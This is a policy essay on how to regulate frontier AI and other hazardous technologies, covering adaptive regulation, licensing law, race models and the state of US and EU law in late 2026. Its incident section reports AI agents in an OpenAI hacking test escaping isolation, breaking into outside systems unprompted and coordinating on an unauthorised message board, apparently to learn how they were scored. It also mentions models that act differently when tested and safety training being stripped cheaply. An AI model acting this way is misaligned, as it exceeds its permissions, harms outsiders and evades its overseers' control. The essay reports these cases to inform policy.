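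### Adaptive regulation

Lowering the screening threshold on a fixed date is a simple example of planned revision. In *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, Bennear and Wiener define adaptive regulation as a process in which officials collect data, learn from it and change their policy over time.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, a George Washington University paper of 8 September 2026, recommends adaptive regulation as the default for emerging technologies because they are often poorly understood at first and keep changing. They may also have a small chance of causing extreme harm or bringing extreme benefits, and people may react to a rule by evading it or campaigning against it.

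Regular reviews help with the lack of knowledge and the pace of change. The paper recommends identifying possible extreme outcomes and planning for them in advance. It also recommends preparing for harm that a rule fails to prevent, since some people will get around the rule. Drone makers did this legally by making 249-gram models, while someone trying to obtain a dangerous virus might look for an old benchtop machine.

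Reviews work best when harm is common enough to count. When disasters are very rare, a reviewer who looks only at accidents might loosen a rule for no good reason. Under the DNA policy, federal scientists will gather better evidence by trying to get dangerous orders past suppliers, so they can find weaknesses without waiting for a real attack. The policy calls for a review at least every four years, while the Senate bill would require one at least every two.

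Reviews also give lobbyists another chance to influence the rules. When European politicians considered revising the European Union's AI Act, civil society groups warned that changes made under American pressure could undermine hard-won protections, according to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026). Legislators can reduce this problem by stating beforehand what evidence would justify a stricter or looser rule, but they can't eliminate it because someone still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough.

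### Building capacity before restricting

Winter and Bullock think governments should prepare to regulate AI before deciding whether to restrict it, an approach they call radical optionality. They assume that AI might transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, and could do so within ten years. Nobody knows what its risks and benefits would be, but its military uses would make some government oversight inevitable. Since building a competent regulator takes years, they think governments should start now.

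Winter and Bullock want AI companies to publish some safety information and report more sensitive details privately to the government. They would protect employees who warn officials about serious dangers, and have governments test models, hire more experts and set voluntary security standards. Most of the cost would fall on taxpayers. They say an abandoned American reporting proposal would have required only about five companies to send an email every few months.

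Waiting helps only if people learn more in the meantime. A government with its own testing laboratory is more likely to learn something useful, which would strengthen the case for waiting.

Winter and Bullock go further, saying that governments should be willing to spend almost unlimited money on these preparations because even a 5 per cent chance of helping would justify the cost. But information has a limited value. In the earlier example of a technology with a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, people should pay at most half of one period's benefit to find out first whether it is. The limit for AI could be extremely high, but officials would still have to compare different ways of spending the money.

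Preparation also helps only if the government gets a warning early enough to act on it. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation might eventually stop being enough. Their approach is better suited to dangers that grow gradually than to mirror bacteria, where it could already be too late to act once the first experiment succeeds.

### Capture by incumbents

Companies can use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. They sometimes gain so much influence over a regulator that it serves them instead of the public, which is called regulatory capture. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists regulatory capture among the risks of DNA screening rules.

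Major American DNA suppliers have endorsed compulsory screening for the whole market. They have a good reason, because careful suppliers now compete with ones that save money by skipping the checks. But large companies can also afford the checks more easily. A screening system that costs $1 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a supplier with $1 billion of sales and 10 per cent from one with $10 million.

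If small companies were exempt from the rules, which is the usual way to protect them, an attacker would buy from one of them. Giving them good, cheap screening software would be better, and the 2024 framework already let suppliers use open-source programs. Hopkins recommends expanding the independent screening industry and using federal performance benchmarks. Established firms would find it harder to exploit a benchmark that any competent newcomer can meet than a rule that requires everyone to use those firms' methods.

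Waiting doesn't prevent capture either. In *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, Wansley (2016) argues that American agencies need so much information to justify a new rule that they delay making one. Meanwhile the industry grows, and by the time the agency has its evidence, companies have enough political influence to block the rule. Wansley gives fracking and e-cigarettes as examples. He proposes an experimentalist model of regulation, which has much in common with adaptive regulation.

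### Political abuse and the Constitution

A government that can refuse a licence can also use that power to punish its opponents. Winter and Bullock cite the dispute between the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic. They think the government appeared to be punishing the company for lawful positions it took in a contract negotiation, by abusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. But they accept that a government might need to use the same powers quickly in a real emergency.

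For that reason they don't propose expanding emergency powers, and they rely on elected politicians to oversee regulators. They also suggest requiring governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Political oversight is a weak safeguard if the politicians approve of the abuse, so companies also need to be able to go to court.

American courts may limit what a licensing law can do. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, support requiring approval for dangerous AI models but examine how the courts might respond. Because the First Amendment protects free speech, courts are suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require permission to speak. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software counts as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train AI, because people write and discuss them, but probably not a model's weights,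 which are numbers that only a machine can use.

Stopping the publication of research would be the hardest measure to defend. The government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a judge did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

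A licensing scheme has a better chance. Mark and Scher say that a scheme that restricts speech needs clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to go to court, and that the government must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. Congress therefore couldn't simply copy drug law, which puts that burden on the company. A court might waive these requirements if it decided that the scheme regulated how software works regardless of what the software expresses.

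Congress would probably also have to pass a new law, because courts don't let agencies claim such important powers under vague old laws. This is a serious obstacle to quick action, but it also makes licensing harder to abuse. A company can challenge a politically motivated refusal much more easily if the law sets clear standards and officials have to defend their decision in court. The demand for prompt decisions may be harder to meet, since officials can't quickly judge a technology that nobody yet knows how to test.

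## Whether advanced AI belongs with consumer software or with hazardous technology

A company can release a new program without anyone's approval and fix it later with an update. OpenAI released ChatGPT this way in November 2022. No American statute yet requires official approval for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time). Few people would want stricter rules for most uses of these models, such as drafting letters or checking code. But a model that is good at checking code may also be good at breaking into computers. Some of the people who build frontier models now compare them with airliners and nuclear material.

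### Aircraft, electricity or uranium

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the best comparison for advanced AI, for now, is with cars, aircraft and drugs, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if companies design them badly. American law treats the three differently (carmakers, for example, certify their own vehicles), and his proposal follows the rules for aircraft. Outside experts would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those dangers and with safeguards against political favouritism.

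In 2023 and 2024, Amodei thought a law written in advance would probably miss the real risks, for reasons he traces to Hayek and the Collingridge dilemma, so Anthropic supported laws that only made developers disclose their safety tests. He now asks for more than that, and says the evidence of 2026 changed his mind. He also thinks the most powerful systems may come to look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials", which might call for harsher rules, but in June he advised against getting ahead of the evidence.

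By November, Amodei (2026) was asking for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: evaluators who work inside the companies, limits to stop AI systems from fully taking over the job of improving themselves, and a slower pace for the whole frontier. He still opposes a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. These proposals go beyond the comparison he made about five months earlier to the Federal Aviation Administration, which doesn't tell Boeing to invent aircraft more slowly.

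Anthropic would gain if compulsory testing kept out newcomers, although the power to block a release would also apply to its own models. Amodei worries that drug regulators will be too slow with the medicines AI helps to invent, and he would let simulations replace some of the tests they now require. This fits reasonably well with wanting strict rules for AI, because companies can test medicines on a small scale first.

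Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology" in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They mean that it is a tool, that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures, and that its effects will arrive over decades because organisations change slowly. Electric power stations had been running for nearly 40 years before factories gained much from them, since owners first had to rearrange the factories. Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet normal, so the label doesn't mean that AI is unimportant.

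On this view, regulation should mostly follow the use. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It missed two-thirds of cases. They say governments "can and must" regulate new uses where errors have serious consequences, as they did when they curbed automated trading after the American stock market briefly crashed in 2010. A medical regulator would judge the sepsis program, and the underlying model would not need a license. But they also write that the risks of AI come mainly from deploying it rather than developing it, which is harder to believe after the events of July 2026.

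Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the nuclear comparison is misdirecting policy, though she accepts part of it. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of a few AI companies can decide almost alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions, so the comparison rightly draws attention to concentrated power. It describes the harm less well. Warheads kill directly and are not released to the public, whereas a released model mostly does damage later, through people who misuse it.

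*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, proposes instead that America treat AI as it treats "nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens, and weapons systems". Federal agencies would sort models into hazard levels, each with its own mandatory safeguards. Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, as they do at large banks and nuclear plants. Military contractors that knowingly hid serious risks could face lawsuits and penalties.

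The paper's nuclear model is hard to apply to AI. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, which inspectors can measure, but AI has no comparable measure. Lawmakers usually use the amount of computing used in training instead, but this is a poor indicator of what a model can do, and it gets worse each year as training methods improve. The agencies would have to base the levels on tests of dangerous abilities, and the paper's six-month deadline for publishing the levels looks optimistic.

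### Harm to people outside the company

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into some of the company's own research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target it.

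METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the following month and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes other incidents: Anthropic has reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from tests, and Meta has disclosed one incident.

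Hugging Face was plainly an outsider, but it knew whom to blame and OpenAI could afford to pay, so lawsuits can deal with harm on this scale. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards. But a victim has to know about an intrusion before suing over it. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the Australian government didn't hear of it until September. That is a good argument for compulsory incident reports, which cost little. The case for requiring permission in advance rests on much larger accidents, where an AI company, like the owner of a reactor, would be unable to pay the damages.

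The break-in also bears on the stage at which a rule should apply. The American drug regulator clears a drug for human trials and then for sale, because a drug in storage harms nobody. The July agents did their damage from inside OpenAI during a test, and in that respect they were more like a microbe in a laboratory than a drug or an aircraft. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly reply that giving a model tools and a route to a network is a form of deployment. But a rule on deployment would then have to cover a developer's own tests, which is much closer to how the law treats pathogens.

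### Gan's model of a race

AI companies can also impose risks on one another. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how this affects the speed at which they develop AI. The model covers three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

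Each of the three companies divides its computing power among serving customers, research to make models more capable, and safety research. More capability research helps a company finish sooner and improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. It also raises the chance of a catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI, that would destroy what all three stand to gain. A company that speeds up therefore gets all the benefit of its better odds but considers only its own third of the loss it risks for the industry.

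In the baseline case, three racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a rule imposed the same research share on all three, chosen to serve their joint interest, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1 per cent.

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Only the 69 months and the 4.1 per cent are results of the model, and he calls his numbers illustrative.

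Gan's estimate of the strength of the contest also rests partly on an assumption, that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research. At that speed, another month's delay would lower the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by 0.083. Companies that were merely impatient and ignored the danger to their rivals would accept the delay for any reduction above 0.0075. The prize is the only other thing in the model that could make them hurry, so he makes it just strong enough to explain the difference. Someone who doubts that companies would race that hard has no reason to accept his estimate of how much the prize matters.

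The rule itself would be drastic. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so a company that cuts its research share still has more to work with later. If *x* is the research share and *T* the time taken in months, the baseline formula is

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1).

Halving the share of computing power spent on capability research from 50 to 25 per cent adds only about four months. To reach 69 months, the share (*x*) has to fall to about 0.06 per cent, which is close to a ban at the start.

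In the model, slowing down makes people safer because it gives safety researchers more time to work. A year of their work cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. If they learned nothing, a slower takeoff could increase the danger by exposing people to risky systems for longer.

Gan's common rule also maximises the companies' joint payoff, not the public's. It leaves out the risk to everyone else's lives and property, which would favour going slower, and the benefit to customers of getting better AI sooner, which would favour going faster.

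The model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates. If a law made every company spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety research, instead of the 5 per cent Gan assumes, but did nothing about the race between them, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall only from 75 to 53.6 per cent. If a single company slowed down voluntarily, its rivals would slow down by less. Like AI companies, American reactor owners share the cost of one another's accidents, but none of them wins the electricity market by finishing a plant first.

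Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if each published its discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead. He accepts that real publication is slower and less complete, and that it helps foreign rivals. It would also help criminals, whom his model does not include.

### Weights that cannot be recalled

When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can add a filter, ban a customer or withdraw the model. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, because anyone can then keep a copy. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and the weights leaked online within about a week. Later that year, Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed the safety training from the largest of Meta's Llama 2 chat models for less than $200.

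Few owners returned Toastmaster's faulty toasters, but a recall of published model weights would work even less well. Once weights are released or stolen, the loss of control can't be undone. This irreversibility is a reason for good security at every leading AI company and for caution about publishing the most capable models. It is a much weaker reason for requiring a license for a chatbot that its maker can switch off.

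An open model's release can be permanent without being harmful. If the model lets people do little that they can't already do with other software, releasing it adds little risk, and keeping it closed would mostly deprive researchers and small firms of something useful. Permanence also benefits them because no company can later raise the price or withdraw the model.

Offering a model through the developer's own servers first is the nearest thing to a small trial. If customers find a dangerous use, the developer can stop it, and it can publish the weights later if nothing serious turns up. The trial is imperfect because someone with the weights can retrain the model to do things it never did on the developer's servers. Evaluators would need to try such retraining before the weights are published.

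Companies can also lose control of a model without publishing it. An AI system that copied itself to other computers might be as hard to recall as leaked weights. None of the agents in the July incident is known to have done this. The dispute over unknown odds includes whether a future system could copy itself and keep people from shutting it down.

### Odds that nobody can calculate

Expert estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction differ too widely to justify either a ban or free release, as the exchange between Tokson and his opponents showed. The July break-in narrows the disagreement a little by showing that models can get out of a test environment on their own. But the damage was limited and people stopped the break-in, so it is much weaker evidence about whether a later system could cause a catastrophe.

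Regulators can use near misses at reactors to estimate the odds of a serious accident because engineers know how pumps and containment buildings behave. Nobody can predict as reliably what a more capable AI model would do once it got past the same controls, so officials can't yet estimate those odds from counts of AI incidents.

Tests of AI models are also less informative than tests of aircraft, partly because a model, unlike a wing, may behave differently when it is being tested. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes said during safety tests that it thought it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Testers can also miss abilities that more skilful users later bring out. If officials required proof, developers could not at present show that a model is safe, and critics often could not show that it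 is dangerous.

This ground therefore supports spending on better evidence before it supports prohibition. Gardiner's version of maximin doesn't justify a general ban on AI, but it fits better if the choice concerns one specific capability with modest benefits. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) takes roughly this position. It calls for compulsory government testing before the release of the most advanced models, and for an "evidence-based conversation" about putting the most dangerous capabilities off-limits.

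### Misuse and the restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could secure their software first. Amodei writes that the model proves AI systems are now "tools of global and national strategic consequence".

In June, the research institute Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them. This is a reason to take Mythos seriously, but it also limits what Anthropic could achieve by withholding it, because on that trend other developers would reach the same level before the end of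 the year.

The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The value of the head start depends on how quickly defenders repaired their software. By November, according to Infosecurity Magazine, the security firm VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Some of those may have been fixed without anyone updating the ledger, but finding flaws seems to have become much faster than repairing them.

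The feared wave of attacks is harder to see in the figures. The French technology site Clubic reported that recorded software flaws for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI but says the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

That low share is a little less reassuring than it sounds, because if the total doubles and the share stays the same, the number of exploited flaws also doubles, from under 700 to about 1,400. Some exploitation also goes unnoticed. Still, if AI were mainly helping attackers, the share should have risen, and it hasn't. The evidence so far suggests that AI's effect is closer to that of earlier automated security tools, which both criminals and defenders used, than to a catastrophe.

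Biology would be different because defences against a germ take much longer to improve. Amodei believes biological risks may soon follow the cyber ones. If he is right, the security argument becomes much stronger, but only for biological capabilities. Even then, a model would supply only part of what an attacker needs, so controls on synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment would still matter.

The security argument also depends on a chokepoint that governments can control, and AI has one only at certain stages. Training a frontier model takes data centres full of advanced chips, which very few companies can make, and the United States has restricted their export to China since 2022. But a trained model can be copied at almost no cost, whereas each new nuclear bomb needs more uranium or plutonium. Once a model's weights are public, controls on the chips used to train it do little to limit who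 can obtain it.

While a model's weights stay private, people can use it only through the developer's servers, so the developer can control access. Microsoft proposes checking customers more closely when the risk is higher, much as DNA suppliers investigate a buyer whose order matches a dangerous sequence. Such checks leave ordinary users alone and can apply to hacking or biology without restricting the model's other uses. They will work for as long as the best freely downloadable models remain well behind the private ones, and governments that rely on these checks need to build up other defences in the meantime.

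### The law in December 2026

Neither European law nor any American statute requires developers to get government approval before they train or release a frontier model. The measures in force mostly require them to test, report and disclose.

| Measure | Status | Main requirement | Main ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; full enforcement powers since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | Harm to outsiders |
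| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety plans, report incidents | Unknown odds |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed; due to apply from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Unknown odds |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls and outside audits | Misuse and harm to outsiders |
| Senate draft of September | Under negotiation | Duty to take reasonable steps against harm | Harm to outsiders |
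| MONITOR Act | Bill | Official approval before release | Very large harm |
| Sanders bill | Bill | Permanent ban on superintelligence | Irreversible loss |

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, keep the model secure and report serious incidents. It must also notify the European Commission, but it doesn't need permission to release the model. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as choosing among job applicants, are closer to what Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

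Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to test models itself, restrict their sale, and fine a provider 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts some research and testing done before a product reaches the market, and some lawyers think the exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped.

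California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks they find in their own use of their models, which a law on sales would not cover.

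In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that the way California carries out the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, and Illinois has also passed a transparency law. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California wants to go beyond disclosure and require audits by outside evaluators, although lawmakers are still learning what such evaluators do and what can go wrong.

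These state laws make sense mainly because the odds of catastrophe are unknown. A published safety plan gives officials and researchers something to check, though it doesn't make a model safe, and they can learn from incident reports which dangers are real. The laws impose little burden and come close to what Winter and Bullock mean by building capacity before restricting.

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of protection: controls on each model during training and use, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms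 as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

The accord covers hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other people's systems. It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. It could still help, since an outside auditor might have noticed weak isolation before July. It may also be getting less voluntary. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside auditors.

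Congress has no statute on this question, but dozens of AI bills were before its two chambers by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Senators were then negotiating a draft that would impose a duty of care. Under that draft, the commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That resembles negligence law, except that an official could demand the proof before anyone had been hurt. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) says the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws.

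Congress is as divided over whether to override state AI laws as it is over safety. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed suspending state laws for three years. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out six principles from its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell. In response, Londono (2026) wrote in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law would be worthwhile only if it replaced the costly patchwork of state rules. His complaint about cost is reasonable, but replacing those rules with a weak federal law would also end state experiments that could show Congress what works.

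The most recent bills are far from that position. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious ones in early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a draft SAFE AI Act from three House members, and a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The MONITOR Act goes furthest and would require approval before any advanced model is released, as drug law does for drugs.

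Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect make official what the Trump administration already does. If so, a statute could protect companies as well as the public, because a licensing law could provide clear standards and a right to go to court, which informal White House approval lacks.

Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and a Cabinet-level department to regulate the industry. His bill makes sense only if the worst outcome would be irreversible and no licence could make it unlikely enough. It also depends on other countries holding back, since a ban that bound only American companies would just move the danger abroad.

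The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills it hasn't passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. They may find more support than they had a year ago. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports that seven of the 26 founding members of a new House group on AI safety are Republicans, and the group's founders cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for starting it. A law that only required approval before release would not have applied to that break-in, because OpenAI had not released the agents that carried it out.
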